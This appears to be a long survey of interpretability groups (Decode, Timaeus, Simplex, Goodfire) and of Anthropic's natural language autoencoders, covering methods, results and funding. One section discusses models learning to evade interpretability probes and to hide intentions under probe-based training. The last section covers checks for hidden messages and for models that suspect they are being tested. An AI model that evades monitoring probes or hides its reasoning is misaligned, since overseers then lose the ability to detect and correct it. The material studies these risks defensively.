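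By August 2026, Decode had moved all of Neuronpedia's work to its own software, interp-engine. Lin (2026) reports in *Introducing: interp-engine* that the software handles more than 40 times as much text per second as the standard Transformers library on one large DeepSeek model. In a demonstration with the J-lens, the advantage was about sevenfold. While comparing its results with those of other tools on more than 50 models, Decode also found errors in those tools and helped to fix them. Such errors can undermine a finding without anyone noticing, so the fixes also benefit people who never use Neuronpedia.

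### Research or service?

Decode is modest about its role. Its documentation says that researchers do research and Decode does "everything else". Most of the well-known methods on its site came from Anthropic, and labs can publish their own tools without help. For example, Anthropic released its own software for displaying attribution graphs, and Goodfire used it.

Neuronpedia's clearest contribution is bringing together different groups' work, which a single lab would have less reason to do. A visitor can graph the same Gemma prompt with DeepMind's per-layer transcoders and with the cross-layer transcoders from Anthropic's fellows, then compare the two graphs. Decode also published a standard file format for graphs, and Goodfire and EleutherAI uploaded graphs they had made with other software.

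Some of Decode's work is clearly research, including SynthSAEBench and Decode's contributions to the absorption study and SAEBench. Other experiments are preliminary. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, fed SAE features into Anthropic's tool for translating activations and found that it sometimes described them sensibly. They called the experiment "super unscientific", did not know why it worked, and asked for a proper study. A volunteer, Francesco Zaffino, published a follow-up within a month.

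Hosting is mainly a service, but a valuable one, and it is hard to see who else would have provided it. Academic careers reward papers more than maintenance. A frontier lab could easily afford the work, but might not want to run its rivals' models free for the public.

### Who pays

Lin built the first version before asking for money. In Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Lin asked for $250,000 to run the site for a year and described working more than 70 hours a week. By February 2024 the earlier grants had run out and Lin was paying the costs personally. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, then provided money.

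Donors have also helped make a lab's release easier to use. Decode sought money on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, to produce pages and descriptions for 40 million Gemma Scope features (*Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*). Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind had made Gemma Scope, suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it. Charity therefore seems to have paid at least part of the cost of presenting a Google release to the public.

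Decode's team is small enough for one departure to matter. According to Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research projects*, a funder who fully funded Chanin's work at Decode was sad that Curt Tigges was leaving, because Tigges was the main person there with a research background. Chanin's arrival filled that gap.

By November 2026, Neuronpedia listed Anthropic among its supporters, along with Open Philanthropy and several other funders. The funding is fair in that Anthropic benefits when outsiders try its methods, but it could also make Decode reluctant to publicize results that embarrass a sponsor. There is little sign of that so far, since the site hosts both SAEBench and AxBench, a Stanford benchmark on which simple methods steer models better than SAEs do.

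University infrastructure depends on some of the same donors. In 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,095,017 over two years for Bau's research (*Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research*). That is about $550,000 a year for one professor's work, more than twice what Lin first requested for all of Neuronpedia.

Decode releases its code and data under the MIT license, according to its donation page, *Decode*, so anyone may copy them and use them commercially. If Decode ran out of money, another group could put the site back online, but it would have to pay for the computers, which were running more than 20 models in June 2026.

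## Timaeus and Simplex: theories from mathematics and physics

Timaeus and Simplex, two small independent groups, begin with a theory from another field, work out what it predicts about neural networks, and test those predictions. Most of the researchers described so far began instead with a trained model and looked for a good way to break it into parts. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models whose parameters can change without changing what the model does. Simplex uses computational mechanics, a branch of physics concerned with how to predict random processes.

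### How flat is the loss?

Some changes to a trained network's parameters raise its loss sharply, while others barely affect it. In the toy network for cats, rain and money, rotating the whole triangle of directions changes every number in W but has no effect on the output. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how much freedom a network's parameters have to change without raising the loss much. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines it by how fast the range of acceptable parameters shrinks as the permitted rise in loss gets smaller.

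Suppose two networks have a single parameter w, and the best value is zero in both. In one the loss rises as w², and in the other as w⁴:

| Permitted rise in loss | Width of the acceptable range for w² | Width for w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

When the permitted rise shrinks by a factor of 100, the range for w² narrows by a factor of 10, or 100^½, and the range for w⁴ narrows by a factor of only about 3.2, or 100^¼. The exponents ½ and ¼ are the LLCs. A parameter that the network doesn't use has an LLC of 0, because its range never shrinks.

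The local learning coefficient (LLC) is different from steepness. A loss of 100w² is much steeper than w², but both have an LLC of ½, because the range of w that keeps the loss within a permitted rise shrinks at the same rate as that rise is reduced. The LLC also measures complexity, since it is the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when the permitted rise is halved. If the data pinned down every parameter of a million-parameter network, with the loss rising quadratically in every direction, the LLC would be 500,000. Real networks are less constrained, so their LLCs are lower.

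Nobody can measure these ranges directly in a large network, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling. They draw random parameter settings near the trained ones, favoring settings with low loss, and calculate:

estimated LLC = t × (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained network)

Here t controls how strongly the sampling favors low loss. With t = 100, the average rise is 0.005 for w² and 0.0025 for w⁴, and multiplying by t gives the expected ½ and ¼. In practice the sampler needs a second setting that keeps it close to the trained network.

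### Stages of training

Singular learning theory offers a reason to expect learning in stages. A Bayesian learner with n examples prefers the solution with the lowest value of n × loss + LLC × ln n (leaving out smaller terms). Suppose a simple solution has an LLC of 5 but a loss 0.02 higher than that of a complex solution with an LLC of 20:

| Examples | Simple solution | Complex solution |
|---|---|---|
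| 1,000 | 54.5 | 138.2 |
| 10,000 | 246.1 | 184.2 |

The learner switches from the simple solution to the complex one at about 6,600 examples, and its LLC jumps.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for such changes in a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads. They estimated the LLC throughout training and divided training wherever the curve briefly leveled off. Only then did they look for what the model had learned in each stage:

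| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Learns which token usually follows the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Forms previous token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads, which continue repeated patterns |
| After 17,000 | None found |

Similar divisions appeared when the researchers retrained the model from other random starting points. The method is appealing because it can signal a change before anyone knows what to look for, though someone still has to work out what changed.

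The theory only partly explains the results. Ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, and Hoogland and colleagues say the connection between the two is not yet understood. The LLC also fell during the third stage, whereas it rises in the theory's standard examples. A commenter on Timaeus's launch announcement had already asked researchers to say whether "phase transition" meant only an S-shaped loss curve or something more precise.

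### Attention heads that specialize

The LLC can also describe one part of a network if the sampler changes only that part. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, measured it this way for each attention head in the same kind of model. When they grouped the heads by the shape of their LLC curves over training, the groups matched the heads' functions. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction heads, had lower values than heads that had memorized many token sequences.

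They then estimated the LLC on computer code alone. The two induction heads had nearly identical values on general text, but one had a clearly higher value on code. The team predicted that this head had partly specialized in code. Removing it did the most harm on patterns with punctuation and special characters, which supported the prediction. This ablation is a good test because it doesn't depend on the LLC. But the model was tiny, and the team trusted the ranking of its estimates more than their values.

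### Working backward to the training data

In 2026 Timaeus moved from describing models to changing them. This work relies mainly on a quantity called the susceptibility, which measures how a property of a model would respond if one piece of training data counted for more. Timaeus estimates it with the same kind of sampling. If the nearby parameter settings that do well on a training example also tend to do well on a test, giving that example more weight should improve the test result.

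*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) grouped tokens by the susceptibilities of a Pythia model with 14 million parameters and found 510 interpretable clusters, about half of which matched SAE features. The agreement is reassuring because the two methods work so differently, but it is unclear whether the unmatched clusters are discoveries or mistakes.

*Patterning* (2026) reverses the calculation: researchers choose the change they want and solve for the weights on the training data that should produce it. The first demonstrations used small models and artificial tasks. In September, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, tried it on a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Reward models score answers and help to train chatbots, but many of them favor long or heavily formatted answers. The team calculated a weight for each of 74,508 pairs of answers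 and retrained the model:

| Test questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: the better answer has the fancier style | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal: both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard: the worse answer has the fancier style | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Average | 66.9% | 66.4% |

The reward model became less dependent on style but did not become a better judge overall. This is still useful, because chatbots learn to exploit a reward model's biases. But the target and the main test came from the same benchmark, which probably makes the result look better than it is.

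The weights also helped to explain a failure. Accuracy fell by 44 points on easy questions where the right response was to help rather than refuse. The team suspected this was because the method had given much less weight to 2,112 training pairs that ranked a long, helpful answer above a short refusal. Restoring the normal weight of these pairs reversed about two-thirds of the drop and preserved the gain on hard questions.

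The amount of compute patterning needs is a serious drawback. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 processors, before any retraining. A rival method, SteerRM, suppresses SAE features for formatting and needs no training. It gained 13.2 points on the hard questions with a different model, compared with 14.2 for patterning. However, patterning's weights also worked on smaller and larger models in the Gemma 2 family, with gains of 16.0 and 13.6 points, so a developer could calculate them once on a small model. On a Llama model, the gain was only 2.8 points.

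### Can anyone trust the estimates?

Lau and colleagues could check their estimator on simplified networks with up to 100 million parameters because mathematicians know the true LLCs of such networks. The true LLCs of large language models are unknown, so *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) tested the estimates indirectly. If a model has a low LLC, rounding its parameters to fewer possible values should do less harm. In Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, the amount of rounding a model could tolerate closely followed its estimated LLC (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit).

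This answers the complaint that the method works only on toy models. Timaeus had already said in its review of 2024 that scaling to billions of parameters removed its main worries about tractability. However, the fit left out some training checkpoints. Urdshals and colleagues also concede that the estimates depend on the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values. *Patterning in Practice* says that theory gives little assurance about what the sampler measures.

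The most thorough test came from three outside researchers, all at UCLA. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) first used ablation and similar experiments to find a circuit in Pythia-1B that matches brackets. They then measured the loss around 144 parts of the model at 154 points in training. Parts whose causal importance changed also tended to change in curvature, with a correlation of 0.51. But much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, and curvature is a simpler quantity than the LLC.

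They also found a problem with the usual sampler. With standard settings, it moved each parameter by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer explored the neighborhood of the trained model. Settings tight enough to prevent this made the estimate depend only on the settings. The usual estimates may therefore be a useful index of complexity, as the rounding experiment suggests, without measuring the LLC as the theory defines it.

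Sampling is also slow, since LLC estimators need many passes through the data. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a related measure of volume that needs only a few samples.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

Simplex asks what a network must keep track of to predict text well. Its theory starts with a process that has hidden states. Suppose there are three, called A, B and C. At each step the process prints the letter of its current state with probability 0.8 and each of the other letters with probability 0.1. It then stays in the same state with probability 0.8 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.1.

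An observer sees only the letters, so the best it can do is to keep a probability for each state. This is its belief state. Each new letter calls for two calculations: multiply each probability by the chance that the state would print that letter and rescale the results to add up to 1, then allow for a possible move. If the letters are A and then B, the belief changes as follows:

| Moment | State A | State B | State C |
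|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After seeing A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After a possible move | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| After seeing B | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| After a possible move | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Beliefs that follow an A lie in one region near corner A, and likewise for B and C. Each region splits into three smaller ones according to the letter before that, and those split again. Plotting the beliefs for every possible sequence therefore produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, even though the process is simple.

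In 2024, Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested whether a transformer contains this pattern in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained a small transformer to predict the letters from a three-state process called Mess3, without giving it any information about the states. They then recorded its activations for all possible inputs and looked for the two-dimensional view of them that best matched the correct beliefs. This view closely resembled the predicted fractal.

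The result is impressive because the theory predicted an intricate shape in advance. But in the example above, the probabilities of the next letter are enough to work out the belief, so the fractal alone would not show that a model tracks anything beyond those probabilities. In other processes, different beliefs can give the same probabilities for the next letter. For example, in text that repeats A, A, B, the next letter is A before both the first A and the second, but the letter after that differs. Shai (2024), in *Building the science of predictive systems for AI safety*, reports that the beliefs found in transformers contain information about the entire future, beyond the next token.

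A follow-up, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), examined how the network computes its beliefs. The observer above updates its beliefs one letter at a time, but an attention head adds up contributions from all the earlier letters at once. The paper found a different fractal in the middle of the network, which it attributed to this limitation, and the correct fractal only at the end.

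### Belief states in larger models

An obvious objection is that a single hidden process determined everything in these toy languages, while real text depends on many hidden variables at once, such as the topic, the grammar and the speaker's mood. Ten independent variables with three values each have 59,049 combinations, so representing a joint belief about them would take 59,048 numbers, while ten separate beliefs would take only 20. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) supports the idea that transformers represent these beliefs separately, which makes the theory much more plausible for large models.

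In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of SAE features with the right shape. Only one group passed both a prediction test and a test of whether changing it affected the model. One group is thin evidence from a model of this size, although the search could easily have missed others. Simplex supported Levinson, an independent researcher, with a scholarship and computing power.

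In two later studies, researchers built the hidden process into the text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hid a variable in ordinary-looking prose and found that a model tracked the correct beliefs about it. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports similar geometry in language models that learn a process from their prompt. These results answer the objection about toy languages better than Levinson's search does, but the researchers still chose the hidden variable. Nobody has a list of the variables behind ordinary text, so researchers can't yet use the theory to predict which shapes will appear in a commercial model. Goodfire also studies geometry inside networks but doesn't rely on this theory.

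### Debts to universities, and interest from labs

Both theories came from universities, as did much of the early work on applying them to neural networks. The paper on the LLC first appeared two months before Timaeus was announced. Two of its five authors list Timaeus as their affiliation. Of the others, Daniel Murfet and Edmund Lau were at the University of Melbourne, and Susan Wei was at Monash University. Murfet came up with the idea of dividing training into stages by the LLC, and Jesse Hoogland and George Wang of Timaeus led the experiments. Timaeus mainly added full-time researchers who could turn the mathematics into experiments on language models. Murfet later gave up a tenured post to direct research at Timaeus.

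Simplex's first paper was also a joint effort. An earlier post says Adam Shai began the work with a philanthropic grant and continued it as an affiliate of PIBBSS, a research program. Sarah Marzen was at Pitzer and Scripps Colleges, and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel was at University College London and Timaeus.

The clearest outside interest has come from the UK government, whose AI Security Institute funded the study of rounding. Lau had joined the institute by 2025. Timaeus otherwise relied on donors, and Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025) lists two grants totaling $1,557,000.

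Frontier labs have shown less interest. In 2026 Timaeus's leaders helped to found Resolution, a larger nonprofit for research on AI alignment. In its launch statement, Resolution acknowledges that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected "how deep learning works at frontier scale". It attributes this to the difficulty of large-scale engineering in small organizations, and to safety research at the labs having narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. Both explanations are plausible, but another possible reason is that SteerRM did about as well at removing a reward model's bias with far less computing power.

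## Goodfire: interpreting scientific models and selling interpretability

Timaeus and Simplex depend on philanthropy, while Goodfire sells its expertise to organizations that build or use AI models. Several of its partners train models on DNA and other biological data. Frontier labs' interpretability teams have mostly not studied such models, which may have learned facts about biology that nobody knows yet. Researchers can't extract these facts by asking questions in English, because a DNA model's inputs and outputs are strings of the letters A, C, G and T.

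### Features in a DNA model

Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, trained Evo 2 on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. The model predicts the next letter, much as a language model predicts the next token. Goodfire trained SAEs on several of the model's layers and found the most interesting features in layer 26 (*Interpreting Evo 2*, February 2025). These SAEs limited the number of active features across a batch of DNA instead of at each letter, so some letters could have more active features than others.

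Some features responded to the parts of genes that code for proteins, and others to DNA left behind by viruses. A few responded to DNA that codes for helices and sheets, two common shapes in folded proteins, although Evo 2 was trained only on DNA. To check these interpretations, Goodfire compared many of the features with existing genome labels, using a score that is high only if a feature activates on most examples of a concept and on little else.

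That score came from *InterPLM*, a 2024 study in which Elana Simon and James Zou of Stanford trained SAEs on protein models. Goodfire extended the approach to a model that covers whole genomes. Goodfire's results later appeared in a peer-reviewed *Nature* paper, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. They mainly show that an SAE can recover concepts biologists already had. Using the features to design new DNA was much harder, and Goodfire reported only "early signs of life".

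### The tree of life

In August 2025, Goodfire reported that Evo 2's activations also reflect how closely species are related. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) describes the method and an attempt to repeat it. For each of more than 2,400 species of bacteria, Goodfire averaged the activations over samples of the genome to get one list of numbers. It then compared the distances between these lists with distances on a standard evolutionary tree.

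Direct distances can mislead if the species lie along a curve. The two ends of a horseshoe, for example, are close together but far apart if measured along the metal. Goodfire therefore also linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbors and measured the shortest route between species through these links. It then trained a projection that kept only the directions in which distances best matched the tree.

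The replication came from participants in ARENA, a training program for AI safety researchers, who had four and a half days and one GPU. The table shows how well each kind of distance correlated with evolutionary distance, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Distance between species | Goodfire | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Shortest route between neighbors | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| After the trained projection | 0.98 | 0.50 |

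The replication supports the general finding but not its strength. Goodfire tested its projection on groups of species it had left out of training, while the ARENA team tested on the same species it had trained on. Testing on the training species normally makes a result look better, so the gap is surprising. The team suspected that the gap came from its choice of species, which covered only three sections of a large dataset. It could not check this because Goodfire had not specified which species it used or how it trained the projection.

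Even a strong correlation would not show that Evo 2 represents ancestry itself. Related bacteria often have similar proportions of G and C in their DNA, so a model that tracked only such simple statistics would reproduce part of the tree.

### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's boldest scientific claim concerns Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model built by the company Prima Mente. Prima Mente trained Pleiades on human DNA and methylation, chemical marks on DNA that help regulate genes. It then used the model to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood, training a classifier on samples from 81 people, about half of them diagnosed with the disease. According to Goodfire's account for customers, Prima Mente needed to narrow down the signals the model might be using before it could test them in experiments and move toward regulatory approval.

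Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) begins with simple probes, which showed that Pleiades accurately represents each fragment's methylation and length. To find out which mattered for the diagnosis, the team trained an SAE and estimated each feature's influence on the classifier. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The team had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's.

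Goodfire then built a simple classifier that doesn't need Pleiades. It started with seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, or 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful. For comparison, it built similar classifiers from methylation and from estimates of which cells the fragments came from. It tested them all on 25 people from a separate study:

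| Signals used | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

As in DeepMind's test of probes, the score measures how well the classifier ranks people, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Fragment length scored highest, but the intervals overlap a great deal. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, moving one of those 12 from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the score by 0.08. The combined classifier scored 0.51 on Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it doesn't detect brain damage in general.

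Cancer researchers were already studying fragment length, so someone might have tried it for Alzheimer's without interpreting a model. Goodfire reasonably says that interpretability helped it choose which of many possible signals to test first. But when it announced its funding a week later, it prematurely called the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering such a model. According to the study, the signal might reflect how the data were collected, and tests on larger groups were still under way.

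The idea of learning from a model's internals came partly from a frontier lab. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, had worked at Google DeepMind on a project that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human, and taught them to grandmaster-level players. This idea is much easier to test in chess than in medicine, because researchers can give players new positions and see whether they improve. Confirming a new sign of disease requires many more patients and an explanation of the biology.

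### Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants

In April 2026, Goodfire and Mayo Clinic, a US medical center, applied Evo 2 to ClinVar, a public database of 4.2 million variants in human DNA. About 2 million of these have uncertain significance, so a doctor who finds one in a sick child can't tell whether it caused the illness. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* presents one tool for predicting which variants cause disease and another for suggesting how.

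For the predictions, Goodfire ran the ordinary DNA and the variant through Evo 2 and trained a probe on the difference between their activations. Most probes average the activations along a sequence, but this one also records which features occur together. On the scale used for the Alzheimer's tests, the probe scored 0.997 on 839,000 single-letter variants, better than several kinds of existing tool. It also scored 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, which it was not trained on.

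These scores come from variants whose effects are already known. Uncertain variants are probably harder to classify, so the probe may be much less accurate where doctors need it most. Goodfire also reports that the probe works on laboratory measurements of mutations in four genes, including BRCA1, which is linked to breast cancer. This evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on ClinVar's labels.

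For the explanations, Goodfire trained other probes to recognize known properties of DNA, such as splice sites, where cells cut and rejoin the RNA copied from a gene. It then measured how far each variant changes the probes' predictions. With invented numbers, the result might be:

| Property | Ordinary DNA | Variant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splice site | 0.95 | 0.10 | −0.85 |
| Regulatory element | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
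| Part of a protein helix | 0.60 | 0.57 | −0.03 |

A language model uses these changes, the disease prediction and information about the gene to write an explanation, which in this case would probably be that the variant disrupts splicing. In a test on 154 well-studied variants, a language model judge rated such explanations 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations written from only basic information about the variant.

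The probes behind the explanations are separate from the one that predicts disease, so an explanation can be biologically plausible without being the reason for the prediction. The probes also can't identify a mechanism that biologists haven't described yet. Goodfire calls the explanations hypotheses for experts to review, and the study was still in peer review when it appeared. Goodfire disclosed in its announcement of the partnership that Mayo Clinic has a financial interest in the technology, so Mayo Clinic is not an outside check.

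### Finding personal data for Rakuten

Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons, Goodfire could not train the detector for this information on real messages. It had to use artificial ones and hope that the detector would still work on messages from Rakuten's customers, many of whom write in Japanese.

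Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector that runs each message through Llama 3.1 8B and classifies every token with an SAE probe. On real messages, it missed less personal data than probes trained on the raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues and DeepMind's team had generally found the opposite. Goodfire suggested several reasons for the difference, including a bigger gap between the training and test data, a smaller SAE and the use of Japanese. In a separate English-only comparison, SAE probes had no advantage.

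The detector scored 96 percent on a measure that combines missed data and false alarms, while the same Llama model scored 51 percent when Goodfire prompted it to find the personal data. Larger models that did about as well as the detector cost 10 to 500 times as much to run.

However, Goodfire also fine-tuned a much smaller ordinary language model for the task. That model matched the SAE detector at finding the exact boundaries of personal data, and beat it when finding half of an item counted as a success. Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is sometimes the better choice, but argues that a company can easily add new probes without disturbing those it already uses. Rakuten did adopt the SAE detector, which is better evidence of practical value than most interpretability methods have, though it doesn't show that an SAE was necessary.

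### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

A language model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact. Developers could reduce hallucinations with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely, but checking every claim to set the reward takes a lot of resources. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) instead took the reward from a model's activations. All seven researchers were at Goodfire, and they used Google's open model Gemma 3 12B.

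They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, check claims that Gemma had made. They used its verdicts to train small probes on Gemma's activations, and then used the probes as follows:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in Gemma's answer.
2. Another estimates how likely each claim is to be false.
3. If a claim looks false, Gemma has to decide whether to keep, retract or correct it.
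4. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. During training, these scores are the main part of the reward.

In one of the paper's selected examples, the model wrote that Babe Ruth had won 12 World Series, then corrected the number to seven. Scoring the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Scoring them using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58 percent. Out of every 100 false claims by the original model, the reduction breaks down like this:

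| Reason | Fewer false claims |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
| Corrections inserted in an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Retractions and corrections deal with the flagged claims themselves | 13 |

Training alone accounts for a modest part of the effect. The reduction was about 31 percent even with the original Gemma, which had none of this training, when the probes flagged its claims and it inserted its own corrections. The full system also generated 32 possible responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to help choose the best, but this made little difference to the total reduction.

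Without inserted corrections, the trained model made about 63 claims per answer, almost the same number as before, so it did not become more accurate by saying less. Its scores on most standard tests barely changed, although it lost two points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A greater concern is that Gemini also graded the final results. If Gemini makes systematic mistakes, the probes may have learned them, and the final test would miss them. The team checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

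### Can a model learn to fool its probes?

Many safety researchers want to use interpretability to detect misbehavior that a model's answers don't reveal. But if developers also train the model on those signals, for example by penalizing it whenever a probe detects a bad thought, it may keep the thought and learn to represent it in a way the probe misses. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this kind of training "The Most Forbidden Technique" and asks whether Goodfire is managing the risk properly.

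McGrath agrees in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026) that the simplest version fails in this way. Goodfire instead runs the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which processes the trained model's text. The trained model can't raise its reward by disguising its own activations, because the probes don't use them.

Even with a frozen copy, the model could still learn to get high scores by writing false corrections. Gemini's checks suggest that this did not happen much, since the answers became more accurate. Prasad and colleagues also found that the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the paper, concludes that changing behavior is "far easier than changing representations". The paper itself is more cautious, saying that the model might learn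 to evade the probes with further training.

The experiment is encouraging, but hallucination is a favorable case. Anyone with a search engine can check whether Babe Ruth won seven World Series, so developers would notice if the probes stopped working. Developers would most want to rely on probes to detect whether a model is hiding its intentions, but they have no comparable way to check those results.

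McGrath suggests using different tools for training and testing. Developers could train with fast methods such as SAEs, then inspect the finished model with slower, more thorough ones, such as AI agents that investigate its internals. McGrath acknowledges that if all the tools rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts, a model that evades one may evade the others too.

Goodfire's longer-term plan is to control what a model learns from each example. Suppose the training text shows correct arithmetic in the style of a pirate. Ordinary training teaches both the arithmetic and the style, and Goodfire wants to let developers choose which one the model learns. Blocking the pirate features directly doesn't work for long, because the model learns another way to represent the style. McGrath says that better algorithms exist but doesn't describe Goodfire's, naming only published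 work that inspired them, including Timaeus's patterning.

The LessWrong post recognizes that choosing between parts of an update is different from penalizing bad thoughts, but leaves open whether the difference is enough. A reply was more hopeful about connecting interpretability to rewards in general, and compared this to an innate reward that may underlie human compassion. Neither side has tested the idea on a model capable of hiding much.

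### What Goodfire gives away and what it sells

Goodfire has released a lot for a company with investors. Besides its SAEs for two Llama models, it published SAEs for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Few independent researchers can run R1, so Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) also offers databases of the text that activates each feature most strongly. Anyone can download the SAE from the *Nature* paper (*Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*) and view the predictions for ClinVar on a free website.

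The company has mainly sold access to software and to its researchers. According to Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, the Llama SAEs also powered Ember, an early product that let customers find and adjust features. Goodfire says in its safety statement that it removed features for harmful content and malicious behavior from Ember. Safety researchers, who may need those features most, had to ask for access. Goodfire now advertises Silico, a platform for examining and changing models. Its biology partners also have to request access, and the company has said it takes on only a few.

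Customers' private data also make the results harder to check. Even Goodfire had no access to Rakuten's real messages when it designed the detector, so outsiders can't repeat the most important test. Studies of fully open models are much easier for other researchers to check. In September 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) reported that Goodfire had used the institute's models to trace unwanted behavior to individual training examples.

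Commercial aims have also affected how Goodfire presents its findings. Goodfire's *Life Sciences*, a page for potential customers, says the Alzheimer's classifier outperformed earlier kinds of biomarker on an independent group, but doesn't mention that the group had only 25 people. The funding announcement says Goodfire used reinforcement learning to halve hallucinations, although most of that reduction depends on using probes and inserting corrections while the model is running. The research reports state these limits clearly.

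## What frontier labs and universities produced in the same years

Frontier labs applied interpretability to their own unreleased models, while Goodfire applied it to open models and its customers' problems. By the end of 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reorganized their interpretability research around practical safety problems. University groups did their best-known work on small models.

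### Turning activations into English

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to translate its activations into words and back. One copy, the verbalizer V, receives an activation h and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the error:

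loss = |h − R(V(h))|²

In the toy network for cats, rain and money, the verbalizer would receive −0.5 and 0.87 and should write "rain". If it wrote "money", the reconstructor would presumably return −0.5 and −0.87, and the error would be about 3 instead of 0.

However, the loss does not require the words to be true. The two copies could score perfectly while using "money" to mean rain and "rain" to mean money. The Anthropic team first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text to prevent such codes. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French worsened the reconstruction only slightly, so the wording probably did not contain hidden messages. The finished systems explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

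The descriptions still contain many false details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentions. General themes were more reliable than names or quotations. Claims that recurred over several tokens were also more reliable. The team could check claims about the text against the text itself, but it had no comparable way to check claims about what the model was thinking.

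Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions kept referring to Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the user were really a Russian speaker. The auditors suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. This is the team's most convincing case, because the descriptions led to a guess that the auditors could check outside the model, in the training data.

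Detecting whether a model suspects it is being tested is harder. The team sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description of any token mentioned an evaluation. Even if only one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, this rule would falsely flag about 5 percent of transcripts. It flagged 4 percent of ordinary coding sessions and more than 5 percent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test in its answers.

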